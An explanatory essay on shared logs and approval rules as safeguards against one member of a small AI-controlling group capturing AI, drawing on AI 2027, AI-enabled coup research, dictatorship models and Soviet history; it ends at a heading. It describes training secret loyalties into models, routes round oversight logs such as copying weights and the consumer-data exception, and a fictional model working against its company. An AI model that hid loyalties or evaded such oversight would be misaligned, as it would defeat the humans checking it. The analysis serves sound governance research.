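# Mutual transparency as a safeguard against one member of a small controlling group capturing AI

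## What mutual transparency means and where the proposal comes from

Mutual transparency is an arrangement within a controlling group, the few people who jointly decide how to train, instruct and use a highly capable AI system. Each member can see what every other member asks of the AI and does to it. The aim is to stop one member from secretly turning the AI against the rest. Capture occurs when one member, or a faction, gains control over the AI that the other members can no longer undo. A defection is an attempt at capture, which breaches the group's agreement.

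Much of the evidence on whether such an arrangement could hold comes from political history, because small groups have shared dangerous power before. Some of it concerns power-sharing regimes, which are governments (usually dictatorships) in which a leader rules with allies who can threaten to remove him. Some concerns collegial executives, which are governments headed by a council of formal equals instead of one person. The application to AI is recent, and one of its most concrete versions comes from a work of forecasting.

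### A committee with open logs

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive, centred on a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The proposal appears in the "slowdown" ending, one of the story's two endings. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's best model may be working against the company. Amid the outcry, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which votes 6–4 to slow down. A month later the President merges the rival American AI projects into OpenBrain and brings their chief executives into the leadership.

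The enlarged leadership is full of rivals, and they have noticed that the model spec, the document that says how an AI model should behave and whose instructions it follows, is vague about who has final authority. A few of the leaders daydream about taking over the world, but none of them acts on it. Some think it would be wrong, and others fear that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AIs would betray them.

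So they make rules. The committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and all of them must approve any change to the spec. Orders that the committee has formally approved outrank those of any single project leader. The spec also prohibits the AIs from helping with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. The most important rule for mutual transparency is that all committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of all model interactions.

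A side note to that rule excludes consumer data from the logs that members can read, to protect privacy. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this harmless because consumers do not yet have the most powerful models. In May 2028 of the same story, however, OpenBrain releases a smaller but still superhuman model to the public. From then on, under the exception as worded, a committee member with an ordinary consumer account could get superhuman help with a plot without the exchange appearing in the logs that colleagues can read.

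The logging rule is tested in March 2028, as a presidential election approaches. OpenBrain's current model could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee members back different candidates. None of them can secretly ask it for help, because the others would see the request, so they have to argue about how it may be used. Some want the sitting government to be able to ask which policies people would like, because the public would benefit too. Others reply that the public would also benefit if the competing candidates could ask. The committee grants both major parties equal access. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this partly to idealism and partly to an implicit threat of whistleblowing, since Congress, the courts and the public would object to a committee choosing the next president.

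In this episode, the logs only rule out the secret request. The fair outcome still depends on how the committee members vote and on their fear of outsiders. That protection is rather weak, since by September the President sits on the committee with a number of allies, while his opponent's candidate has hardly any backers there. The election stays mostly fair because enough members choose to keep it fair.

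*AI 2027* presents its slowdown ending as a forecast and does not endorse many of the actions in it. The forecast draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but a story cannot show that the arrangement works. An aside on power grabs comes closer to advocacy. It lists useful ways to get advice from superhuman AI without enabling a takeover, one of which is to allow particularly powerful capabilities only under monitoring by many humans aided by their own AIs. *AI 2027* therefore supports the general idea, but the committee itself is a guess at what ambitious and frightened people might agree to.

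The fear behind the proposal predates the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues quote an email from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others. In the email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Sutskever argued against any structure that would let one person become a dictator if they chose to.

### Three routes to capture

In their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar named three dangers that a member could use to capture AI: AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Davidson went through them in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

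An AI's loyalty to an institution's leader can be entirely open. In Davidson's example, tension with China is rising, the United States is rushing AI into its armed forces, and the head of state declares that military AI will of course obey the commander-in-chief. The head of state argues that drones have never checked whether an order was legal and there is no reason to start now. Critics point out that this would make a coup easy, but the head of state has supporters and pushes the plan through. Davidson thinks the plan could succeed without brilliant strategy or either of the other two dangers. He believes it would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text, read line by line, forbids it.

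A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI, to serve a particular person or faction. A head of state may not need one, having enough authority to demand obedience openly, so it is more useful to someone who could never get such a demand accepted. Not every system needs to have the loyalty. Davidson suggested that if 10% of military AIs were secretly loyal to the plotter, and the other 90% stood aside in any constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. Open authority can also turn into secret loyalty. *AI 2027* describes a spec that tells the AI to follow the chief executive's orders. The chief executive then orders it to make the next generation secretly obedient to him, and that generation can do the same for its successor. Once a model has been trained, the main defence is an alignment audit, which investigates the model for hidden objectives.

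Exclusive access means that one person or faction can use AI capabilities that everyone else lacks, such as strategic advice far better than any rival can get. Davidson was less sure that exclusive access alone could enable a coup. He told AXRP that the obvious use of such advice is to work out how to get loyal AIs into critical systems, either through open political manoeuvring or by planting secret loyalties. Using force without that step would require something like a hidden set of automated weapons factories, which depends on much stronger assumptions about what superintelligent AI could do.

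A log open to all members helps more against some of these dangers than others. It works best against exclusive access, because when a member asks the model for a strategy, every colleague who checks the log can see it too. It can expose an attempt to plant a secret loyalty, but only if the attempt goes through a channel the log covers. A member who copies the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who has them run or retrain it) can do the work on other machines, which the log doesn't cover. The log is nearly useless against open loyalty, because everybody can already read in the spec that one person is in charge. The others need the power to refuse the change, which is presumably why the committee in *AI 2027* has a sign-off rule as well as a log.

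### The staff who could say no

People plotting to seize power have always needed help, and this has been a safeguard even though nobody designed it. Davidson explained that leaders who try to take all power for themselves today rely on many other people, so they must offer justifications their supporters can accept. Soldiers are the extreme case. American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same, so it is very hard to get their help with a coup. Even after a successful coup, its leaders depend on others. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because discontent was widespread and the country could not function without the cooperation of the discontented. Sufficiently capable AI could replace the soldiers, the officials and much of the workforce, and would carry out instructions with far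 less resistance.

The same thing can happen inside an AI company. Suppose an executive wants the next model to be secretly loyal to him. With a human staff, he needs people to prepare the training data and run the training, and the people who test the finished model must miss the loyalty or agree to ignore it. Any of them might refuse, and might also tell a colleague, a board member or a newspaper. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee itself exists because an employee leaked a memo. If AI agents do all these jobs and obey whoever instructs them, no other human sees the executive's order.

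That replacement is already under way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured the work of the company's own agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. This is a success rate for tasks of that length, so it doesn't measure the agents' share of the company's research. OpenAI maintains that humans are still central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The staff can therefore still refuse. But the agents do especially well at monitoring training runs, a job that puts a person in a good position to notice something odd.

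Under mutual transparency, a member's peers would replace subordinates as witnesses, because they would see even the orders that no subordinate sees. They are an imperfect replacement. An engineer could stop the training by refusing to run it, at least until the executive found another engineer, but a peer doesn't stop it just by reading about it in a log.

### Seeing, blocking and punishing

In a hypothetical example, a committee of five company executives and four government officials controls a single AI project. Each of the nine has a staff and AI assistants, and can give instructions directly to the project's best model. Each member watches the other eight, which makes 72 pairs of watcher and watched. One executive tells the model to slip examples into its successor's training data so that the successor will side with her in any dispute among the nine.

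Suppose first that the committee has only a shared log, a record of the members' dealings with the AI that all nine can open. The log is tamper-evident, meaning the others can detect any later deletion or change, so she cannot quietly remove Friday's entry. One of the other eight reads it on Monday morning. If the training finished on Sunday, the new model already exists and may already be at work.

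An approval threshold is the number of members who must agree before an act can go ahead. If changes to training data need the approval of six of the nine members, a member who wants to make one must first persuade five colleagues. A two-person rule is a lighter form of the same protection. It requires at least two authorised people to carry out or approve a dangerous act, so the member would need only one accomplice. The nine can vote on changes to the spec or the training data, but not on every question that they and their staffs put to the model in a working day. A log can cover all of these requests, and for most of them, such as one for campaign advice, it is the only check.

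Punishing means what the other eight do to her afterwards, such as cutting off her access, expelling her or handing the evidence to a prosecutor. They can do this only if they still have the means, which a completed capture would take away. They may also need help from an outside enforcer, meaning a court, legislature, army or public able to make the members keep their agreement. Punishment also matters before the act, because a member who expects her colleagues to read the log and act on it has a reason not to send the Friday instruction. That reason is much weaker if she expects them to read it and do nothing.

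Strictly speaking, mutual transparency means only that members of the group can see what the others are doing. The scenario's committee also required unanimous approval of the spec, which gave each member a strong power to block the others. It had little means of punishing a member itself, beyond the threat that somebody would reveal what that member had done.

### Visible to whom?

A log that all nine members can read may be closed to everyone else. The public in *AI 2027* knows very little about the people in charge. When voters at town halls in September 2028 ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats without giving details. His opponent wants Congress to have control instead, but the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and most of the public stops asking.

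A group can be open with the public without its members being open with one another, or the reverse. A company can publish its model spec while its executives keep their conversations with the model private, even from one another. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution, for example, describe the values and principles that the models are supposed to follow, but not who has asked a model for what. Companies also reveal little about how they are automating their research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for more openness about five kinds of information, including progress in automating AI research and how companies manage its risks, and notes that the law requires companies to disclose hardly any of it.

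The invented nine could therefore be fully transparent to one another and agree, unanimously and on the record, to keep the AI for themselves. Their log protects each member from the other eight, but it protects outsiders only if at least one member objects and is willing to take its contents to somebody who can act on them. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether their own committee gives up its power or keeps it, and they think a member who goes to Congress or the press is one of the things that could decide the outcome.

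## Could the other members stop one they caught?

Suppose that all eight of the executive's colleagues on the hypothetical committee open the log on Monday, read her Friday instruction and agree that it was an attempt at capture. The log has exposed the attempt, but it protects them only if they can still stop her. Before a group decides what to log or who should read it, it has to settle whether the other members could stop someone they caught, because the prospect of being caught deters little by itself.

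Arms-control specialists faced the same problem during the Cold War. In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what happens after detection. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls this the fundamental question about compliance with arms-control treaties. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already examined how likely the risk of detection is to fail to deter a violator who doesn't expect the consequences to outweigh his gains. The consequences he considered ranged from world opinion and the injured country's political response to military measures. Some of those military measures would only restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty, and others would go further.

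In a controlling group too, it matters whether the other members only undo the damage or go further. If the eight only delete the training examples that the executive planted, she has lost nothing and can try again next month.

### How likely failure has to be

Let G be what a member gains if her attempt at capture succeeds and L what she loses if the others stop her, both compared with keeping to the agreement. Let p be the chance that they stop her. On average the attempt is then worth

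(1 − p) × G − p × L

to her. This is negative, and so gives her a reason not to try, when p is greater than G/(G + L).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the chance of being stopped has to exceed 50% to deter a member. With AI, the gain is probably larger than the loss. A member who fails might lose her seat, her career and perhaps her liberty, but an ambitious person could value sole control of the most capable AI far above these. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. If the others only undo the damage, she loses nothing by failing, so only certain failure would deter her.

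To stop an attempt, the other members have to detect it and then respond successfully, so the chance of stopping it is the product of two probabilities. If they have a 95% chance of detecting it and their response then has a 60% chance of working, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. That is enough to deter a member only if her gain from succeeding would be less than about 1.3 times her loss from being stopped. It falls far short when the gain is ten times the loss.

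A perfect log would hardly change this. Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 100% lifts the overall chance to 60%, which deters members whose prize is worth up to 1.5 times the loss. If the committee leaves the log as it is and raises its response's chance of success from 60% to 95%, the overall chance becomes about 90%, and the limit rises to about 9.3 times the loss. The two chances count equally in the formula, so a group with a poor log and an excellent response should fix the log first. But a group that has worked hard on transparency is more likely to have a good log and a weak response.

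The condition assumes that a member compares average outcomes and knows the odds. In practice she acts on her own estimate of the odds, so a sufficiently overconfident member might go ahead when her real chance of failure is 95%. Her stakes can also change. Someone who expects her colleagues to vote her out next month has less to lose than she had a year ago, and someone who thinks a rival is about to attempt capture has less to gain from keeping her word. In *AI 2027*, the leaders who hold back because they fear their allies would betray them are making roughly this calculation, and their p is high because they need other people.

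### The share of allies who must rebel

The 60% in that example was an assumption. Research on dictatorships comes closest to explaining what would determine the figure in practice, since a dictator's allies also have no court to turn to if he breaks his promises.

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), the political scientists Boix and Svolik ask why some dictators accept parties, councils and legislatures that may constrain them. In their model, a ruler holds a share λ of the country's power. This is too little to govern alone, so he recruits allies who have power of their own and promises them part of the benefits of ruling. No independent authority can make him keep the promise, because one strong enough to do that would also check the power that he and his allies want to monopolise.

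The ruler can cheat by refusing to pay what he promised, or by using government secrecy to claim that there is less to share than there is. The allies can punish him only by rebelling and replacing him with a challenger. A single ally is too weak to do this, so each has to guess what the others will do. An ally faces punishment if he joins a rebellion that fails, and loses his benefits if he stays loyal through one that succeeds. Nobody knows exactly how strong the regime is. Each ally receives a slightly inaccurate signal of its strength and doesn't know what signals the others have received.

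A rebellion succeeds if a large enough share of the allies join it. That share is

(k₀ − kₜ) / (k₀ − λ)

Here k₀ is the share of power the ruler and his allies hold together at the start, and kₜ is the level of support at which the ruler loses office at time t. The numerator is therefore the amount of support he would have to lose to be removed, and the denominator is the power his allies hold.

If k₀ = 0.6 and kₜ = 0.5, the ruler falls once he has lost 0.1. If his own share is 0.3, his allies hold the other 0.3, and a third of them must rebel to remove him. If his share is 0.45, they hold only 0.15, and two thirds must rebel. If his share is above 0.5, he survives even if every ally deserts him, so no rebellion can succeed, however many people know he cheated.

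The share of allies a rebellion needs also affects whether anyone dares to start one. An ally whose signal leaves him undecided between rebelling and staying loyal can't tell whether the others have seen more or less encouraging signals, so he may as well treat every possible turnout as equally likely. He then gives the rebellion a two-thirds chance of success if it needs a third of the allies, and a one-third chance if it needs two thirds. If he would gain as much from a successful rebellion as he would lose from a failed one, he needs better than even odds, by the same calculation as for the ruler's temptation, so he joins in the first case and stays loyal in the second. A ruler with a share of 0.45 is therefore safer than the required fraction of allies alone would indicate, because each ally is also less willing to rebel when he doubts that enough others will join.

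The same numbers can describe the invented committee. Suppose the executive holds 0.3 of the relevant power, including computers, loyal staff, guards and legal authority. Six colleagues whose cooperation she needs hold 0.05 each, and the other two members and people outside the committee hold the rest. Two of the six can bring her down by withdrawing their cooperation. If she holds 0.45 and they hold 0.025 each, four must withdraw.

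### What a council adds

In this theory, the threat of rebellion does the enforcing. A council or a legislature makes the threat work better, in two ways.

One purpose of mutual transparency is to prevent unnecessary rebellions. In a bad year even an honest ruler has nothing to share, and his allies can't easily tell him from a ruler who is keeping everything for himself. Since they can punish him only by rebelling, a mistaken suspicion can destroy an arrangement that both sides were honouring. Boix and Svolik argue that regular meetings in a politburo, governing council or legislature reduce this difference in information, so ruling coalitions survive circumstances that would otherwise break them up.

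A shared log could likewise reassure the members of a controlling group. An executive who retrains a model over the weekend for a good reason looks much like one planting a secret loyalty if her colleagues know only that she did it. If they can read what she asked for, they don't have to act on that fear. The deterrence condition leaves out this benefit because it covers only guilty members.

The other job is to make a breach of the rules visible to everyone. An institution has rules about who takes part and how it reaches decisions, and the allies can see when the ruler ignores these rules. If he stops consulting the council, they have a warning, even though they may not know what he is hiding. Similarly, if a committee member started working with the AI outside the log, her colleagues would have a warning once they noticed that her usual entries had stopped.

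Both benefits depend on the balance of power. Boix and Svolik predict that when it shifts far enough towards the ruler, he will abandon the institutions altogether. In a group that relies on a log, a sufficiently powerful member would then have no need to hide from the log, because she could switch it off.

### How good is the evidence?

Boix and Svolik tested whether the balance of power affects institutions by tracking which dictatorships had a legislature over time. Nobody can measure the balance of power inside a ruling circle directly, so they used two stand-ins, the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War. Both were related to the existence of legislatures in the directions their theory predicts. The reasoning is presumably that a ruler who controls a single valuable export needs fewer allies, and that many dictators lost a foreign patron when the Cold War ended.

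They also collected new data on how long dictators stayed in office. Leaders whose regimes had such institutions lasted longer, and economic downturns endangered them less. Alongside the statistics, they studied the history of the Soviet Politburo and the political development that led to the long, stable rule of Mexico's dominant party, the PRI.

These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence about cause and effect. Dictatorships did not get legislatures at random. Leaders who were already secure may have been the ones who could safely allow a legislature, in which case security would explain both the legislature and the long tenure. The end of the Cold War changed aid, trade and ideas about legitimate government at the same time, so it is an imprecise measure of a ruler's strength relative to his allies. Legislatures and parties were also so common that having one distinguishes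 few regimes from the rest, and some must have constrained nobody. According to Boix and Svolik, the proportion of dictatorships with a legislature fell below 60% only in the mid-1970s, and between 80 and 90% had at least one party from 1950 to 1990.

In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, a later review of the field, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) explain that the data can't easily settle the matter because force is never used when the threat of it keeps an agreement stable. An observer cannot tell whether a ruler obeys the rules because he fears his allies or because he has come to accept the rules as normal. Similarly, a committee's log might show no attempt at capture for ten years because the members could stop one, or because none of them had wanted to try.

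Meng and colleagues also argue that an agreement shares power only if it shifts power as well as handing out benefits, so that breaking it would harm the ruler. Citizens of Saudi Arabia, for instance, receive well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no way to hold the government to the bargain. Likewise, a right to read the log is only a benefit unless the readers can act against the member they are reading about.

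### Shared beliefs or hard facts

The economist Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, offers a different account of how supporters restrain a leader, in which information plays a larger role. In this account, a leader needs captains to fight off challengers, who turn up at random. Between battles he can rule without the captains, so he is tempted to stop paying them. If each captain deals with him privately, a captain he cheats will desert, but the others never hear of it and keep serving.

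A court where the captains regularly meet changes this. A cheated captain can complain there, and if he is absent without explanation, the others can tell that something is wrong. They can then all lose trust in the leader together. No captain wants to fight for a leader whom the rest have deserted, since that leader will probably lose and never pay. So each has good reason to withdraw if he expects the others to, and equally good reason to stay if he expects them to stay. Game theorists call each of these stable patterns an equilibrium. The court has power over the leader because it can move everyone from the trusting equilibrium to the distrustful one.

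On this account, a shared log seems to make a very good court, since every member learns of a breach against any one of them. But Myerson's numerical example shows that this knowledge may not be enough. Suppose his unit of time is a year. The leader receives 90 a year and faces a challenger once every five years on average. He must pay each of his 30 captains 2.5 a year, which costs him 75 and leaves him 15. By Myerson's formulas, which account for the risk of defeat, his position is worth 100 if he keeps paying them and future income is discounted at 5% a year.

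Suppose the leader stops paying, and the court can only ensure that nobody fights for him when the next challenger arrives. Until then he keeps all 90, and his position is worth 360, so he will cheat even with the whole court watching. Myerson calls this a weak court. In a strong court, the general loss of confidence brings a challenger and the leader falls at once, so cheating is worth nothing to him and he pays. Both courts know the same things about him, but only the strong one can remove him immediately.

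Boix and Svolik think Myerson's account gives beliefs too much weight. In an earlier draft of their paper, they accept that shared expectations could in principle coordinate a rebellion, but they doubt that expectations often decide whether one happens or succeeds when the stakes are so high. They argue that it depends on political facts, such as who holds how much power and what the allies gain by supporting the ruler. Their model builds this in through the private signals. If every ally knew everything that mattered, then over a wide range of circumstances a rebellion by all and a rebellion by none would both be stable, and which one occurred would depend only on beliefs. When each ally is slightly unsure of what the others have seen, only one outcome is stable, and the political facts determine which.

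This seems a fair objection for dictatorships, since people plot against dictators in secret and with poor information. It applies less well to a group with a shared log, which is meant to remove this kind of uncertainty. All nine members see the same entry, and each knows that the others can see it. That is much closer to Myerson's court, and everybody might again know about the breach while each waits for somebody else to act. But the log records what the executive asked the AI to do, not how many guards would obey her or which colleagues she has promised a place in the new order, so the members are as uncertain about those things as a dictator's allies.

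Myerson's theory also describes how people with both the information and the power to act can fail to coordinate. A court protects only people its members regard as their own. If the leader cheats somebody they consider an outsider, his reputation at court may not suffer. The invented committee has an obvious division of this kind, between its five executives and its four officials. If the executives see the officials as intruders, an attempt to cut them out might not alarm the executives until it was finished. A ruler can also prevent coordination by spreading suspicion among his supporters, which is how Myerson explains tyrants who abused their own courtiers, such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin.

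The members' expectations of one another therefore matter only if together they have enough power to bring the executive down. If two of six colleagues could do it, a common understanding that all six will act makes the threat credible. That understanding won't help if even all six acting together would fail.

### When AI takes the allies' place

None of this theory considers AI, and applying it to a controlling group is an inference. But AI seems most likely to change the theory's central factor, which is how much power a ruler holds without anyone's help.

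AI could replace the people whose help a plotter has always needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the technologies that could greatly concentrate power, even in one person. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that governments have little oversight of the AI systems that companies use internally, which makes it easier to act secretly and quickly.

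In the model, AI that does the work of allies and obeys one member raises that member's λ. The executive in the earlier example starts with 0.3 and depends on six colleagues with 0.05 each. Her share grows if AI agents that answer only to her gradually take over work that her colleagues' people used to do, such as running and guarding the data centres. When it reaches 0.4, three of the six must withdraw to bring her down, where two used to be enough. At 0.5, all six must withdraw, and beyond that they cannot bring her down even by acting together. The danger accelerates because the first increase of 0.1 adds one to the number who must withdraw, and the second adds three.

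This can happen even if her own share doesn't grow. AI could also lower kₜ, the support she has to keep to survive, if it lets the project run smoothly with fewer people cooperating. With her share still at 0.3, a fall in kₜ from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the required share of rebels, from a third to two thirds.

Mutual transparency can fail as a safeguard even while the log keeps working. If the log still detects 95% of attempts but the chance of a successful response has fallen from 60% to zero, the chance of being stopped is 0.95 × 0 = 0. The threat of a loss, however severe, does not deter a member who is sure that nobody can impose it.

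Myerson's model supports the same conclusion, even though it relies heavily on beliefs. In it, a leader keeps his promises because he will eventually face challengers and need captains who fight for him willingly. Myerson notes that courtiers must also monitor his recruiting, since a leader who could always hire new supporters would have no incentive to pay the old ones. AI agents that can be copied at will would give him a nearly unlimited supply of new captains. The two theories differ on what makes allies act together, but both imply that a leader who doesn't need allies has little to fear from them.

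Real projects are probably some way from this point, because they still depend on people who can refuse. AI also doesn't have to increase one member's power relative to the others'. If all nine have equal use of the same models, and no system obeys any of them alone, better AI may strengthen the other eight as much as the member they are trying to stop.

This suggests a balance-of-power condition for any controlling group. No member, together with the AI systems that would follow her against the others, should have enough power to stay in control if all the others stopped cooperating with her. Ideally she should lose control if only a few of them did, because some will hesitate and others may be on her side. A committee of nine could check this for each member in turn by asking whether she could still run the model, pay for the electricity and keep the other eight out of the building without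 their cooperation.

To meet the condition, the others must physically hold something she needs. Meng's *Accessing the State* argues that institutions constrain an autocrat only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and limits the leader's discretion over power and resources. In an AI project, the others would need real control over some of the computers, the model weights, the money or the security staff, beyond membership in the group and access to the log.

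Whoever can stop a defector can usually also attack an innocent colleague. Meng and colleagues argue that the force that lets allies defend an agreement also lets them overthrow a ruler who is keeping it. They conclude that sharing power makes sense for a ruler only if his rivals would then choose not to use their new strength against him. In the committee, an official who can cut off the executive's access after a breach can also cut it off the day before an important vote. Giving one person this power would replace one possible captor with another, so stopping a member should require several people to act together.

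Meng and colleagues describe Meng's theory that rulers are most vulnerable early in their tenure and grow stronger as they consolidate control, which gives the rest of the elite a reason to act soon. A log could be most valuable at this stage, because it can show that one member is moving more and more of the project's work to agents that answer only to her, even if no single entry looks like an attempt at capture. The eight can still refuse the next transfer while her share is 0.35, but by the time it has passed 0.5 they can no longer stop the transfers they see in the log.

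## Ruling groups with no one above them

A small group that runs a dictatorship has no court or electorate above it, so its members have to enforce their own agreements. Such groups are therefore the closest thing to a test of the balance-of-power condition. There have been many since 1945, and scholars have tallied the ways their leaders lost power.

### How dictators lose office

Milan Svolik, a political scientist who co-developed the model of rebelling allies, compiled a record of leadership changes in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) summarises the results. About two thirds of the changes broke official rules or established conventions. The military took part in almost half, and about a third involved open violence. Government insiders removed more than two thirds of the rulers who lost office unconstitutionally.

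A dictator's colleagues are the most likely to remove him, but a count of irregular removals can't show their reasons. It doesn't distinguish a coup against a ruler who had cheated his allies from a coup by an ambitious general against a ruler who had kept every promise.

Attempts to remove a ruler by force often fail, too. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* reports 236 successful coups and 235 failed ones in dictatorships between 1950 and 2014. About half of the attempts therefore succeeded, but the totals exclude plotters who gave up earlier for lack of support. The 60% chance of a successful response assumed for the invented committee looks a little high by comparison.

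### Offices that carry power

Meng asked why some dictatorships outlive their founders. Parties, legislatures and constitutions are too common to fully explain this. Between 1946 and 2008, 93% of dictatorships had constitutions, yet 44% of their leadership changes were not peaceful.

Tanzania and Guinea both began independence with a single ruling party, a legislature that met regularly and scheduled elections. Under its first president, Julius Nyerere, Tanzania adopted term limits and a rule that made the vice president the successor. Its presidents also kept the defence ministry and the vice presidency filled, and seldom replaced the vice president. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré had no prime minister or defence minister for more than half his time in office, and the defence ministers he appointed lasted less than three years on average. When he died in 1984, the army seized power before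 anyone had settled the succession, then dissolved the party and the legislature and abolished the constitution. Tanzania's regime had gone through four peaceful changes of leader by the time Meng wrote.

The contrast illustrates Meng's argument that a vice president or defence minister gains resources and followers through access to the state, and that the rest of the elite then know whom to rally around if the leader cheats them. Meng and colleagues add that when somebody other than the ruler is defence minister, the ministry rather than the ruler deals directly with the officers who command troops.

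Meng tested the idea with data on cabinets and constitutions in 46 African states from 1960 to 2010. The political scientist Ken Opalo summarised the findings in a review for the newsletter Democracy and Autocracy (2021). Leaders who took office in a weak position were more likely to accept constraints. The constraints made regimes significantly more stable under weak leaders but made little or no difference to stability under strong ones. Only arrangements that moved power from one part of the elite to another made a peaceful handover more likely. A controlling group that wants constraints should therefore adopt them while no member is strong, since a member who has become strong has no reason to agree to them.

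Opalo doubts that a cabinet post is worth so much. A president can dismiss a disloyal minister, or leave him in place and surround him with loyal officials. Opalo also objects that a leader's strength changes over time. Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana and Kenneth Kaunda in Zambia came to power amid the euphoria of independence, but later challenges weakened them and they responded by hoarding power. Meng accepts in reply that a leader can be strong against one group and weak against another. Cameroon's Ahmadou Ahidjo, for example, shared out cabinet posts but kept the army under his personal control. As with the data on legislatures, cause and effect are uncertain here, because a ruler who already feels safe takes less of a risk in naming a deputy.

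### The Soviet leadership after Stalin

Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, studies the power struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao, and argues that rules had little to do with who won. Personal standing and compromising information about rivals counted for more than policies or patronage. Torigian describes a "knife fight with weird rules", which were vague enough that a contender who was losing in one body could appeal to another. Rival leaders also gave soldiers and secret police conflicting orders, so they had to decide which to obey.

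When Stalin died in March 1953, the few men on the party's Presidium (the Politburo under another name) said they would lead collectively, but they could not watch one another equally. Lavrentiy Beria ran the Interior Ministry, which had just absorbed the secret police. His men guarded the other leaders and could tap their telephones, and his archives held papers on what they had done under Stalin. He also had his own troops, but the regular army answered to the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin.

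Colleagues who wanted to remove Beria had to sound one another out in person, and then they turned to the army, which he didn't control. On 26 June, officers including Marshal Georgy Zhukov and General Kirill Moskalenko walked into a Presidium meeting and arrested him. Some of them had got past the Kremlin guards in Bulganin's car. According to the official record, a secret court sentenced him to death in December.

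Historians still disagree about what Beria had done to provoke his arrest. The men who arrested him accused him of preparing to seize power, but they needed a justification, and their memoirs give conflicting accounts of who led the operation. Policy doesn't explain much, since Beria had recently come to support liberalisation and a more flexible economy. In a review of Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, the political scientist Victor Shih is persuaded by the book's explanation that Beria's colleagues knew him as a mass murderer and could not trust him, whatever he proposed.

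Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model, by Daron Acemoglu and others, in which the distribution of power alone leads to the same outcome. Four men have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. Any subgroup that outweighs the rest can eliminate them, and nobody can promise to stop after the first elimination. The man with 10 outweighs any two of the others, so whoever helps him remove a colleague can expect to be next. The other three have a combined power of 12, so they can remove him, and they do so because they will be safe from one another afterwards. None of them outweighs the other two, and if two of them removed the third, the stronger of the pair could then eliminate the weaker.

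If a fifth man with 20 is added, the other four have 22 between them and could overthrow him, but the man with 10 won't help because he would be the next to go. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest thinking of the fifth man as Stalin, and the researchers who built the model cast Beria as the man with 10. The example fits partly because its numbers were invented to match a known outcome. Egorov and Sonin, who both work with such models, warn in *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024) against mistaking them for descriptions of actual dictatorships. Still, the logic applies to any group without an enforcer. On the invented committee, the second most powerful member might protect the most powerful one, even after reading proof of a defection in the log.

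In June 1957, Vyacheslav Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich and their allies won a seven-to-four vote on the Presidium to remove Nikita Khrushchev as party leader. Zhukov, by then the defence minister, refused to recognise the decision. He demanded a meeting of the full Central Committee, the larger body that formally chose the leadership, and used military planes to bring its members to Moscow. At the meeting he accused Molotov and Kaganovich of authorising the execution of 38,679 people during Stalin's Great Terror. He quoted a condemned commander's letter begging for his life, and the abuse the two men had written on it. Members shouted "Butchers!" Khrushchev kept his post, and four months later he dismissed Zhukov.

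In October 1964, Leonid Brezhnev and other deputies of Khrushchev, supported by the head of the KGB, called him back from a holiday on the Black Sea and told him to resign. The KGB guarded him and ran his telephone lines, so he had no safe way to call for help. According to his son Sergei, a bodyguard of one of the plotters had warned the family weeks earlier, and Khrushchev had asked a colleague to look into the story before going on holiday.

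In *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* (2022), Torigian complains that political scientists and historians have shown little interest in Khrushchev's removal. He argues that Khrushchev was still exceptionally powerful, and that his deputies removed him because they feared he was about to replace them. If Torigian is right, the deputies acted more to protect their own positions than to punish Khrushchev for breaking an agreement.

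Shih thinks Torigian goes too far in dismissing the rules. People can make a rule more credible by following it for years, even if nobody outside enforces it. Only a handful of men at the top of the party competed for the leadership, and no ambitious provincial official joined in. Zhukov commanded an enormous army but never tried for the top post, which Shih attributes to the deep-rooted principle that the party controls the guns. He concedes that Beria's arrest broke sharply with formal procedure.

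The events of 1957 fit both views. Without Zhukov's planes, the Presidium's majority might have removed Khrushchev before the Central Committee could meet. But flying a few hundred officials to Moscow was worth doing only because Khrushchev's opponents could not openly deny the committee's authority over them.

### China from Deng to Xi

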